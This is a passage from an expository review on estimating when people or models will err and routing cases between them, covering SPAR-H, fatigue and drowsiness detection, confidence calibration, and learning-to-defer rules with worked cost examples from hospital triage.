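The approach rests on an old observation that a model of an expert's policy can outperform the expert because it applies the policy consistently. The model can catch a tired operator overlooking a warning sign that she normally heeds, but not an error that she always makes, because it will have learned that error as part of her policy. It may also raise an alarm when she departs from habit for a good reason, such as a radio message that is not among the recorded features.

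Even a very accurate model of an operator will give many false warnings if her lapses are rare. Suppose she makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and departs from her usual policy by mistake in 50 of them. If the model reproduces her policy 95% of the time, it will flag about 48 of the lapses and about 48 of the 950 normal decisions, so half the warnings will be wrong.

A recent extension of Cognitive Shadow adds a second model that predicts when the system's recommendations are reliable. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) describe a three-phase project to test both models. They have reported the first phase, in which people worked without the system.

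The participants, mostly university students, watched ships on a simulated surveillance display. Each ship had seven features, such as whether its identification signal was on, and the display marked suspicious features in red. Participants had to classify a ship as friendly if it had up to two red features, uncertain if it had three or four, and suspect if it had five or more. The features changed twice during each 12-minute scenario, so participants had to keep rechecking the 30 ships. They could see the rules during a training scenario but had to remember them for the three scenarios that followed.

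The researchers recruited 39 people and excluded four low-scoring outliers, leaving 35 for analysis. Average accuracy was 80.8%. Participants recognised at least 95% of friendly ships in every scenario, but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones. When they called a ship suspect, they were right at least 90% of the time, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Most mistakes put a ship one category too low, and participants rarely confused friendly ships with suspect ones.

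Schulze and colleagues interpret this pattern as a conservative strategy of avoiding false accusations. But a participant who overlooked a red feature would also place the ship too low, so the pattern alone doesn't show that participants were being cautious. The distinction would matter to a designer, because a better display could help people who overlook features, while people who are reluctant to accuse might need different instructions.

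The confusion matrices pool all participants for each scenario, so they show what the group tended to get wrong, not whether each person had a distinctive pattern. The study also collected decisions to train Cognitive Shadow. A model of these decisions should smooth out many of the errors if participants undercount at random, but if they consistently put borderline suspects in the uncertain category, the model will learn to do the same.

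In the second phase, Cognitive Shadow will recommend a category for each ship, and in the third it will add a confidence value. Those phases will measure accuracy, workload and trust, and could show whether the warnings help. But the task may be a poor test of policy capturing itself, because a simple program could classify every ship correctly by counting red features, without learning from anyone. Capturing expert judgement is more valuable when nobody can write down the rule.

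### Error probabilities from working conditions

When an organisation has no record for the person who will do a task, it can still estimate how often people fail under the expected conditions. Engineers developed human reliability analysis to do this, largely for nuclear power. An analyst identifies an action that operators must take during an accident, estimates the probability that they will fail, and uses that probability as one input in calculating the plant's risk.

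SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts from a base error probability of 1% for diagnosis and 0.1% for action. Diagnosis includes any thinking, from interpreting instruments to deciding what to do, and action means carrying out the decision, such as pressing a button. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. A few of them are:

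| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | × 10 | × 10 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Extreme stress | × 5 | × 5 |
| High complexity | × 5 | × 5 |
| Little experience or training | × 10 | × 3 |
| Extensive experience or training | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |

If a crew has barely enough time to diagnose a fault but other conditions are normal, the error probability is 0.01 × 10 = 10%. If the crew also has little training and is under high stress, the multipliers come to 200 and the result is 200%, which is impossible. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

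error probability = bM / (b(M − 1) + 1)

where b is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers. In this case it gives 2 / 2.99, or 67%. The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A base probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 200 gives odds of 200 to 99. Since odds can grow without limit, the probability never exceeds 1.

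The standard worksheets apply this correction only when at least three factors are worse than normal, so adding a third adverse factor can lower the estimated probability of error. With barely enough time and little training, the uncorrected probability is 0.01 × 100, or 100%. Adding high stress triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 67%. Applying the correction in both cases would give 50% without high stress and 67% with it, which at least puts them in the right order.

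An analyst's choice of ratings can change the estimate tenfold for the same situation. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, an official supplement to the method, give the example of an action so complex that it takes longer to carry out. If the analyst rates complexity as high and the available time as barely enough, the probability of an error in the action is 0.001 × 5 × 10 = 5%. Whaley and colleagues consider this double counting and advise the analyst to rate only the main cause, which gives 1% if that is time and 0.5% if it is complexity.

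Most of the multipliers come from an earlier reliability method rather than from new measurements of operators, as Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory documented in 2007.

To test such methods, researchers compared predictions with the performance of real operating crews in a nuclear plant simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarises the results. According to *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018), 13 teams of analysts made predictions for two kinds of accident, and 14 crews then faced those accidents in the simulator. Two teams used SPAR-H. The teams predicted the probability of each failure and the conditions that would contribute to it, without knowing the crews' results.

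For some tasks, the teams' estimated error probabilities differed by more than a factor of ten, so they could not all have been close to the true failure rate. The crews' results can show that an estimate for a hard task is badly wrong. If half the crews fail a task with a predicted error probability of 1%, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. For easier tasks, 14 crews are too few to test the estimates. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 19%, so predictions of 0.1% and 10% are both compatible with the result.

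*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise with crews on an American plant's simulator. More than one team applied each method, which helped separate a method's weaknesses from differences between the analysts using it. The NRC has since developed a new method, IDHEAS-ECA, and its analysts have begun applying it to failures they previously assessed with SPAR-H.

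These comparisons support a modest use of SPAR-H in delegation. It can help a team notice that a task combines several bad conditions and decide which to improve. Estimated error probabilities of 2% for one task and 1% for another are a weak reason to treat the tasks differently. SPAR-H also cannot help a team choose between two colleagues in the same conditions, unless their training or fitness differs, because it describes an average operator. Whaley and colleagues note that analysts cannot know which individual will face the situation, and that people handle stress differently.

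### Fatigue models

SPAR-H treats fatigue as part of fitness for duty, which has only a few possible ratings. Fatigue models predict how fatigue changes hour by hour. Many of them build on the two-process model from sleep research, which combines a need for sleep that grows during waking hours with a body clock that raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours.

In a common version of the two-process model of sleep regulation, the need for sleep runs from 0 to 1. While a person is awake, its distance from 1 shrinks exponentially with a time constant of about 18.2 hours. During sleep, the need shrinks exponentially with a time constant of about 4.2 hours. Someone who wakes at 0.10 reaches 1 − 0.90 × e^(−16/18.2), or 0.63, after 16 hours awake, and 0.76 after 24 hours. After the 16-hour day, eight hours of sleep bring the need back to about 0.09, while four hours leave it at 0.24. The body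 clock is near its low point in the early morning, so a night worker can have a high need for sleep at the same time as the body clock lowers alertness.

An organisation can run a fatigue model on planned shifts and expected sleep, without attaching sensors to anyone. Researchers often compare the model's predictions with results from a vigilance test, in which people press a button as soon as a signal appears. Responses slower than half a second count as lapses. The test is a reasonable stand-in for watching a road or a radar screen, but it is less directly linked to errors in diagnosis. An analyst would need outcomes from the actual task to turn a fatigue score into an error probability.

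The basic equations don't capture how the effects of sleep loss build up over many nights. For someone sleeping four hours a night, they predict that performance will settle into a repeating daily pattern after about two nights. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, studied 48 healthy adults who either spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks or stayed awake for three days. In the four-hour and six-hour groups, performance kept getting worse throughout the two weeks, and some deficits reached the level seen after one or two nights without sleep. Later models add a slower process to represent this build-up. People also differ greatly in how much sleep loss impairs them, so a model fitted to averages can underestimate one person's impairment and overestimate another's.

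### Monitoring an operator's state

Sensors can detect signs that a particular person is impaired now. Driver-monitoring cameras often measure where the driver is looking and the share of time the driver's eyelids are at least 80% closed. Heart-rate monitors track the pulse and the variation in the time between beats, which change with mental effort and sleepiness but also with exercise, caffeine and illness. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), in which slower rhythms tend to strengthen as people become drowsy.

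A detector can score well by learning the quirks of the people who supplied its training data. A stricter test is to train it on all participants but one, test it on the person left out, and repeat this for every participant. *EEG-Based Cross-Subject Driver Drowsiness Recognition With an Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network* (Cui, Lan and colleagues, 2022) reports this test on recordings from 11 people in a driving simulator. The car drifted out of its lane at intervals, and drivers had to steer it back. The detector classified short stretches of EEG as alert or drowsy, and the correct label depended on how slowly the driver reacted. It was right 78.35% of the time on people left out of training, compared with about 50% for guessing.

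Reaction time is closer to an error than a general rating of tiredness would be, since a slow response to a drifting car is a failure at the task. But the test compared only clearly fast reactions with clearly slow ones, and a detector in a real car would also have to classify those in between. Eleven people are also too few to represent the variety of drivers.

Real driving would also produce many more false alarms than a balanced test suggests, because drivers are alert most of the time. If a driver is drowsy 5% of the time and the detector is right 78% of the time in both states, only about one alarm in six would be correct. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove some false ones but delay the warning.

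Much research on operators aims to detect workload rather than predict errors. In a typical experiment, people do an easy and a hard version of a task, and researchers train a program to identify the version from measurements of the eyes, heart or brain. A program that always identifies the version correctly may still predict errors poorly, since people often work hard and succeed. Suppose a person spends half their time under high workload and makes errors in 4% of cases under high workload and 2% under low workload. A perfect workload detector would have a discrimination of only 0.59 for errors.

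The maritime study shows the difference between workload and error, although Schulze and colleagues measured workload with questionnaires, not sensors. Participants reported lower workload in training, when they had the rules in front of them, but they were not significantly more accurate than in the other scenarios. Accuracy differed between scenarios, from 77% to 85%, without a significant difference in reported workload. Both comparisons would have misled a supervisor who used workload to predict errors.

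Workload measurements can be useful for deciding when to offer help or hold back a non-urgent message. A monitoring system should be used to take a case away from someone only if tests show that its signal predicts errors on that kind of case, in people it was not trained on, and better than a model based only on the task's difficulty and the hours since the person last slept.

### The person's own confidence

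The simplest way to predict whether a person will be wrong is to ask how confident they are. People know things that no sensor records, such as that they were interrupted halfway through an image or have never seen a similar one. A confidence rating for each case can also distinguish cases that a confusion matrix or fatigue model would treat alike. Kerrigan and colleagues chose not to use such ratings because people have difficulty calibrating their confidence and giving ratings takes time.

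If a person's confidence ratings tend to be higher when they are right than when they are wrong, an analyst can use past outcomes to recalibrate the ratings, as with a classifier's probabilities. Different people may need different corrections, so each person needs their own record of ratings and outcomes.

The maritime study shows why the form of the question matters. Participants rated their overall performance once per scenario, averaging 74 out of 100. Even a perfectly calibrated overall rating could not have shown which ships they had misclassified. The ratings were also similar across scenarios in which accuracy differed. In a separate measure, participants answered true-or-false questions about what had happened and said how sure they were of each answer. They got 57% to 67% right, when guessing would average 50%, and were overconfident by 8 to 14 percentage points.

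A person's confidence is least reliable when their judgement is impaired. In Van Dongen and colleagues' experiment, people on short sleep were largely unaware of how far their performance had fallen, and their sleepiness ratings rose much less than their lapses did. A tired doctor who reports feeling fine may be sincere but wrong, so a hospital should check self-reports against hours of sleep and time on shift.

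### Privacy, fairness and short records

Surveillance is the most common objection to modelling individual workers. A gaze tracker can record every moment of inattention in a shift, and heart or brain recordings may reveal illnesses that an employer has no right to know about. A safety system can reduce this risk by processing and deleting the recordings on the device and transmitting only a warning, but workers have to trust that the employer will not later ask for more. A fatigue model based on rosters collects far less data, so an employer should show that sensors predict errors appreciably better than the roster model does before installing them.

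European law makes a similar distinction. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble excludes physical states such as fatigue from the definition of emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers. The act also classifies any system that allocates work according to individual behaviour or personal traits as high-risk. This would cover many personal competence models.

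Managers can also use an estimate made for safety to decide pay or dismissal. That would be unfair to people who take the hardest cases, unless the model adjusts for difficulty as item response theory does. A camera may also mistake someone's naturally low eyelids for drowsiness. Defenders of the models point out that managers already judge their staff, often on impressions that nobody can inspect or appeal. A documented estimate can be fairer than an impression if workers can see it, challenge it and have errors corrected.

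Using the estimates for discipline would also distort the data. People who expect punishment have a reason to hide mistakes, avoid difficult cases and overstate their confidence. Aviation has long used confidential reporting to separate learning about errors from blame, and an employer could do the same with competence models. The separation is hard to maintain when the model is used to assign work, because someone who stops receiving difficult cases may lose income, standing and eventually skill. Kerrigan and colleagues also warn that people who cannot see how a system combines their answers with a machine's may lose trust and disengage.

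The shortage of recorded errors makes personal models less useful and less fair. Suppose Anna has missed tumours in 8 of 40 images that contained them, while a colleague has missed 4 of 40. Anna's observed miss rate is twice as high, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate is 9% to 36%, and her colleague's is 3% to 24%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Employers can insert test cases with known answers, although people may take more care if they recognise a test. When a record is as short as Anna's, it helps to start the estimate from the average of comparable colleagues, and the result will stay close to that average. It would justify a second reading for the kinds of image that most readers miss, and more test cases for Anna, but not the conclusion that she is the worse radiologist.

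## Deciding who takes a case

A router needs a rule that turns estimates of competence into a choice of team member. If every member has time for whatever the router sends, the best rule gives each case to the member with the lowest expected cost, which is

Σ_k P(error k | m, x) × (cost of error k) + (labour cost of m)

where m is the member, x is the case, and k runs over the kinds of error, such as a missed emergency or a false alarm. The assignment of one case does not affect the cost of another, so choosing the lowest cost for each case also gives the lowest total. If every error costs 1 and labour is free, a member's expected cost is simply its probability of being wrong, and the rule picks the member most likely to be right.

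Researchers call it deferral when a machine delegates a single case to a person or another expert. Learning to defer is the study of how a system can learn from data when to defer.

### An example with unequal costs

Suppose a hospital's model assigns a patient's message a calibrated 10% chance of being an emergency. On a common scale of loss, a missed emergency counts as 20, a false alarm as 1, and a nurse's review as 0.3. The nurse detects 90% of emergencies and clears 85% of other messages.

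| Option | Chance of being right | Misses | False alarms | Review | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "no emergency" | 90% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model raises the alarm | 10% | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Nurse decides | 85.5% | 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.3 | 0.635 |

A router that chose by accuracy would leave the message with the model, which would output "no emergency" at an expected loss of 2. Sending the message to the nurse would reduce the expected loss to less than a third of that. Raising the alarm automatically would also have a lower expected loss than "no emergency", the most accurate answer, although nine in ten such alarms would be false.

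The same calculation gives a rule for every message. If p is the model's probability of an emergency, the expected loss is 20p for saying "no emergency", 1 − p for raising the alarm, and 0.45 + 1.85p for asking the nurse. Asking the nurse has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 2.5% and 19%, so the model should dismiss messages below that range and raise the alarm for those above it. A rule based on accuracy would send the nurse messages with p between 14% and 89%. It would dismiss many messages she should see and send her many that should have set off an alarm at once.

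A hospital may find it hard to say that a miss is exactly 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but at p = 10% the nurse remains the best choice as long as a miss is between about 5 and 46 times as bad. The decision is more sensitive to how well she handles this kind of message. If she detected only 60% of emergencies among the messages to which the model gives 10%, her expected loss would rise to 1.235, and the automatic alarm would be the better choice. The hospital could not tell this from her average detection rate over all messages.

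For a fixed model, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the rule as deferring to an expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, the penalty for using the expert. If every error counts as a loss of 1 and c is 0.05, the expert must be at least five percentage points more likely to be right. C. K. Chow studied the related trade-off between errors and refusals in 1957 and 1970, for systems that could decline to answer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats such refusal as a special case of deferral with one expert and a constant penalty.

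### Several experts

When there are several experts and their labour is free, the router lets the model answer if its most probable answer is at least as likely to be right as the most reliable expert. Otherwise, it sends the case to that expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) write this rule in terms of the probability of each possible answer and each expert's probability of being right in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*.

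A reviewer's fee can change who should take a case. Suppose the hospital also has a specialist who detects 98% of emergencies and clears 95% of other messages, but whose review costs 0.6. At p = 10%, the specialist's expected cost is 0.04 + 0.045 + 0.6 = 0.685, slightly more than the nurse's 0.635. As p rises, the expected cost of the nurse's misses grows, and the specialist becomes worth the fee.

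| Model's probability of an emergency | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Model says "no emergency" |
| 2.5% to 13% | Nurse |
| 13% to 26% | Specialist |
| Above 26% | Model raises the alarm |

The router may also be able to choose what information an expert receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to this choice. For each expert, the router finds the source of advice, or no advice, that gives the lowest total of expected error cost and fee. It then compares the experts on these totals. Suppose a test result costing 0.1 would raise the nurse's detection rate to 98% without affecting her false alarms. Her expected cost at p = 10% would fall from 0.635 to 0.575, so the test would be worth buying. It would not be worth buying for a specialist who already knew everything it could show.

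### When experts have limited time

The rule that minimizes expected loss may send an expert more cases than they can handle. With a single expert, the router should rank cases by how much deferral would reduce expected loss and send those at the top. Suppose the nurse can take only one of three messages, with emergency probabilities of 5%, 10% and 15%. Compared with the model's better action, her review would reduce expected loss by about 0.41, 0.27 and 0.12, respectively. She should take the lowest-risk message, and the model should raise the alarm on the other two. The reduction is greatest near 5% because the model's two actions have about the same expected loss there.

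Soen and colleagues note that c, the penalty for deferring a case, can be used to limit the number of deferrals. Developers can raise c until the router defers only as many cases as the team can review. In practice, they often use a sample of past cases to set the threshold that gives the deferral rate they want.

When each expert has their own workload limit, choosing cases for one expert at a time can cause avoidable errors. Suppose Anna and Ben can take one case each. On case 1, Anna would be right 95% of the time and Ben 90%. On case 2, Anna would be right 90% of the time and Ben 60%. Giving Anna the case she is best at leaves case 2 to Ben, and the pair will get 1.55 cases right on average. Swapping the cases raises that to 1.8. The router therefore has to choose all the assignments together. Alves and colleagues took this approach in 2024, using estimates of each expert's errors to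 assign cases under individual workload limits.

### Two ways of learning the rule

The more direct way to build a router is to estimate how likely each member is to be right and compare the estimates. Developers start with a finished model and a set of cases for which they have both the correct answers and the person's answers. They use these to train a program that predicts from each case how likely the model and the person are to be right. CoDoC, a deferral system for medical screening, works roughly this way. If the estimates distinguish between kinds of error, the hospital can later change the length of a shift or how heavily it weighs a miss without retraining anything.

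The other way is to train the predictor and the router together. A small predictor may be unable to learn every kind of case. If the person reads chest images well, joint training can let the predictor do badly on those and learn the images the person finds hard. Developers would lose this advantage if they trained the predictor first, without regard to the person. But a jointly trained predictor depends on that person's strengths, so a change of staff may mean retraining it as well as the router.

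Training normally adjusts the router's settings in small steps. A small step usually changes no decision, so the number of wrong decisions stays the same and does not show which direction is better. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose lowest point should lead to the same decisions as minimising that number directly.

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag introduced an influential surrogate loss that treats "defer" as an extra label. For each training case, the loss is −log q for the correct label, plus −log q for "defer" if the person was right, where q is the probability the system gives that option. Suppose that, among images of a certain kind, 70% show a tumour and the person classifies 80% correctly. The loss is lowest when the probabilities of "tumour", "no tumour" and "defer" are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which makes them 39%, 17% and 44%, so the system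 defers. This is the right decision because the person is correct on 80% of these images, while the model would be correct on 70% by always answering "tumour".

Many systems fall between the two approaches. In Mao's two-stage method, developers first train the predictor with an ordinary loss, then train a router for it with a surrogate loss. This avoids retraining the predictor, which may be very expensive for a large model.

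### What consistency guarantees

Researchers usually require a surrogate loss to be Bayes consistent, meaning that as the average surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the average cost of the resulting decisions approaches the lowest possible with the information the router has. For one standard surrogate, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues prove that the excess cost of the decisions is at most 2√(C₀u), where u is the excess surrogate loss and C₀ is the highest possible cost of a case. If C₀ is 1, an excess surrogate loss of 0.01 limits the excess cost to 0.2, and lowering that limit to 0.02 requires an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001.

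A loss without this property can lead the router to the wrong choice, however much data it is trained on. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a loss that multiplies a term for choosing an expert by a term for choosing advice. One expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with advice from an expensive source. The other has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. Under one version of the loss, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. The router picks the second expert because its score is lower, even though the first expert's score is high only because it includes a source that the best choice doesn't use.

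Consistency describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, and a real router may be far from that limit. The standard proof also lets the router's scores be any function of the case, while an actual program can represent only some functions. Mao brings the theory closer to practice by proving bounds for particular families of functions and finite amounts of data. The guarantee also usually applies to only one deferral cost. Soen and colleagues point out that a router that is consistent at one cost need not be consistent at others, yet developers often train a single router and then move its threshold.

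A consistent method can also waste data. Suppose an expert with a particular source of advice always costs 0.2 in total, but the developers buy that source for only about half the training cases, chosen at random. A common correction doubles the weight of those cases and gives the rest no weight. If the method's upper limit on costs is 2, a formula derived by Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues shows that the estimated cost after 100 cases has an average of 0.2 but a standard deviation of 0.18. The expert's cost never changes, so all of this variation comes from how many times the developers happened to buy the source. The estimate is correct in the long run but could easily rank this expert below one that costs 0.3.

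An option's error rate is easier to estimate with a reference expert whose result is available for every case. Suppose the option fails 10% of the time when the reference expert succeeds and 60% of the time when the reference expert fails. If the reference expert fails on 20% of cases, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. Every case helps to estimate the reference expert's failure rate, and therefore the option's error rate, even if nobody obtained the option's advice for that case.

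### How training can neglect good experts

Problems with surrogate losses can get worse as a team adds experts. In the tumour example, suppose seven more experts join the first, and each of the eight is right on 80% of the images. Adding equally good experts should not change whether the system defers. But with the extra-label loss, the shares must cover eight "defer" options, so each falls to 10.8% and "tumour" falls to 9.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 5.6 percentage points to 1.4, which leaves less room for error in training.

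Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues show that this loss also gives too much weight to easy cases. A case that six of the eight experts got right has seven times the influence on training it would have if none had. Much of the training therefore goes to cases where the choice of expert hardly matters, which leaves less for cases where it does.

A later method, PiCCE, avoids this by rewarding only one correct expert per case, the one with the highest current score. This lowers the scores of the other correct experts. If two equally good experts begin with slightly different scores, the one with the higher score tends to stay ahead. A specialist in a rare condition can therefore fall behind before the system has learned what the specialist is good at.

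As a remedy, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues propose keeping the estimates separate. One output gives the probabilities of the possible answers, which add up to 100%. Another output for each expert estimates that expert's chance of being right, and these estimates need not add up to 100%. They report that, in tests on two image datasets and one of forest cover types, only this method stayed stable as experts were added and improved on the classifier alone in all three. The method still trains everything together, but its router compares the same quantities that separate competence models would provide.

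### Simple estimates against trained losses

Soen and colleagues studied a small neural network that classified images and could defer to an expert, which was another network and usually a larger one. Both networks were already fixed. The study compared simple estimates with specially trained losses as ways to decide when to defer. Their own method, the density-ratio loss, weights the training cases once to favour those the small network does well on and again to favour those the expert does well on. It then trains a program to tell the two weighted sets apart and defers cases that look more like the expert's.

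The table shows the accuracy of the whole system on clean images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object. The small network alone scored about 60.6% and the larger one about 67.9%.

| How the router chose cases | 10% deferred | 25% deferred | 50% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 61.4 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| Low confidence of the small network | 62.5 | 65.1 | 68.2 |
| Estimated difference in accuracy | 62.8 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
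| Estimated confidence of the larger network | 62.6 | 65.2 | 68.2 |
| Two-stage surrogate loss | 62.1 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Density-ratio loss, better version here | 62.7 | 65.4 | 68.2 |

The simple estimates did about as well as the density-ratio loss and better than the two-stage surrogate. Even when only the small network's own confidence determined which images to defer, the pair was more accurate than the larger network while deferring only half the images. With random labels added to some classes of the training data, the estimated difference in accuracy again did better than the two-stage surrogate, reaching 61.2% accuracy compared with about 60% when half the images were deferred.

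The methods differed more when the expert was a specialist. Soen and colleagues trained some expert networks on all the images of certain classes but only a fifth of the others. On skin images, the small network's confidence and the two-stage surrogate both did very badly. Confidence is risky to rely on here because a network can be unsure about the same images on which the specialist is weak. The estimated difference in accuracy beat the density-ratio loss on the skin images, though its results varied more between runs. It failed badly with a specialist in tissue images, which Soen and colleagues suggest may have been caused by overfitting. Across the datasets with such problems, the density-ratio loss was usually best or second best.

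These results support starting with a simple estimate and checking it on held-out cases, especially if the experts specialise. They are weaker evidence about teams that include people, because all the experts were neural networks. On CIFAR-100, the router could learn from 5,000 images that the expert had labelled, whereas a hospital may have far fewer answers from each doctor. The repeated runs retrained only the router, so the reported variation doesn't include the effect of using a different pair of networks.

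### Combining answers or choosing one

A team can also combine a person's answer with a model's instead of choosing between them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses how both approaches affect calibration. It defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, so a forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of outcomes within every group. A forecaster has to know more to be calibrated on finer groups.

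Suppose a radiologist can distinguish lumps with irregular edges, 90% of which are cancer, from lumps with smooth edges, 60% of which are cancer, but the model cannot. In the analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues, the person gives a single answer, with frequencies that match these probabilities, so the radiologist says "cancer" for 90% of irregular lumps and 60% of smooth ones. If both kinds are equally common, 78% of the lumps she calls cancer really are. A program that receives only her answer and the model's output will give every lump she calls cancer a 78% chance of being cancer. This is correct on average, but too low for irregular lumps and too high for smooth ones.

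The radiologist knew the difference, but her one-word answer left it out. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss occurs under fairly general conditions, even when the answers are combined in the best possible way. In their simulations, the combined forecasts were perfectly calibrated for the groups the model could distinguish. For the groups the person could distinguish, the average error was 0.09 when the person and the model relied on related information and 0.14 when their information was independent. Combining answers through a confusion matrix has the same problem, and it can also count evidence twice if the person and the model have looked at the same image.

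A combined forecast that loses this calibration can still be more accurate than either member's, particularly if the person knows something the model does not. Collecting several answers from the person, or training the model to take account of the person's groups, would recover some of the information a single answer leaves out.

Delegation avoids the loss because the chosen member's answer goes through unchanged, but the router has to identify the cases on which each member is more accurate. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a group of images, and the radiologist is right on 95% of those with dense tissue and 75% of the rest. The router has to detect dense tissue to send her only the images she reads more accurately than the model.

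Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated router makes the best decisions only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases the person should take from the rest. The router doesn't need the exact probability for each case. An estimate of 90% for the dense images would lead to the same decision as 95%, since both are above the model's 80%. They also recommend giving the router both the case and the model's output, so that it doesn't have to learn separately where the model is confident.

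As a person's expertise becomes more detailed, the router needs finer groups to track it. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the router might eventually need so much of the person's knowledge that the person becomes unnecessary, but this seems too strong as a general conclusion. A router can learn that a radiologist is usually right about dense tissue without being able to read images of it. Predicting who will be right can be much easier than finding the right answer, and delegation is most useful in those cases.

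### Information only the person has

A router cannot choose well if the person's advantage depends on information the router never receives. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a group of cases that the router cannot tell apart. A doctor knows half the patients personally and is right about 98% of them, but only 58% of the others. Her average is 78%, so the router gives every case to the model and the team scores 80%. If the router's input showed which patients the doctor knows, it would send her those and the team would score 89%.

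More training data would not help a router that sees only the same features, because it would estimate the doctor's average of 78% more precisely but still make the same decision. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the best possible router without the missing information will generally perform worse than one that has it. The exception is when the missing information never changes who is better. If the doctor were right about 98% of the patients she knew and 85% of the others, the router could send her every case without losing accuracy.

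The doctor may be able to supply the missing information without reading the case. In this example, a list of the patients she has treated would be enough. A team could also let people claim cases from a list, though looking through the list takes time that the router was supposed to save. Neither solution works if the useful information appears only during the examination, such as a patient's answer to an unplanned question. A hospital may then do better if the doctor sees more patients than the router recommends, or if her judgement is combined with the model's output.

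When a router rarely defers to a person, it may be because the person has little to add, or because the router can't detect when the person's knowledge matters. To find out which, a team can send the person a random sample of the cases the model would normally keep, and look for something that distinguishes the ones where the person does better.

### Queues

A case sent to an idle expert gets an immediate answer, while one sent to a busy expert waits and delays others. A fixed limit on deferrals does not account for this difference. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a router that accepts a language model's answer or sends the question to human experts, depending on how confident the model is and how many questions are already waiting.

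The router defers when the expected cost of accepting the model's answer is higher than the full cost of deferring, which includes the expert's fee and the extra waiting the question will cause. In the main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, an expert's review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. One question arrives in every round, and the experts have a 35% chance of completing a review between rounds, so they can review at most about 35% of the questions in the long run, however bad the model's answers are.

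If there were no penalty for waiting, the router would defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With the penalty, the threshold depends on the queue. In the last round, when no more questions will come, a question with b others ahead of it waits (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 further rounds on average.

| Questions already waiting | Average further wait | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
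|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 69% |
| 4 | 13.3 rounds | 35% |
| 7 | 21.9 rounds | 9% |

Earlier in the day, the thresholds are never higher than the 69% in the first row, because deferring a question can also delay questions that arrive later. When eight questions are waiting, the queue is full and the router has to accept any answer the model gives.

A long queue thus makes the router accept answers that are probably wrong. This minimises the total cost for a given number of experts, but a hospital that often reached the lower thresholds would have a strong reason to employ more staff. Waiting may also be more dangerous for some cases than for others, but Saketos and colleagues assign the same waiting cost to every case. In the hospital example, suppose each hour of delay has a cost of 2 if the message is an emergency. For a message with a 10% chance of being an emergency, waiting then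 adds an expected cost of 0.2 per hour. Without a wait, the nurse's review has an expected cost 0.265 lower than an automatic alarm, so the alarm becomes the better choice once the wait exceeds about 80 minutes. If the chance is 15%, the limit is about 25 minutes.

The router also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. In these experiments, confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On a set of medical exam questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one small Qwen model and 68% for a smaller one. A router that treated the agreement score as the probability of being right would never defer those answers. Over 100,000 questions, its extra loss relative to a router that knew the true accuracies from the start was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method. Treating the score this way did much less harm on two sets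 of mathematics questions, where the score was more informative.

Learning is difficult because the router gets feedback on an answer only after it defers the question and an expert reviews it. If a few early answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the router may permanently stop deferring at that level. Ali and colleagues describe the same problem for a robot whose partner happens to fail an easy task. Saketos and colleagues propose a method that uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which makes the router defer more at levels where it has few reviews. Each of these deferrals provides information but also lengthens the queue, so the router still balances it against the harm of waiting.

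Saketos and colleagues used real questions and real model answers, but they simulated the queue and assumed that the experts were always right. Real experts make mistakes, and may make more when a long queue puts them under pressure. A router that sends cases to real experts would need to estimate their accuracy at the current workload as well as the wait.

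## Trials of case-by-case delegation in medical screening

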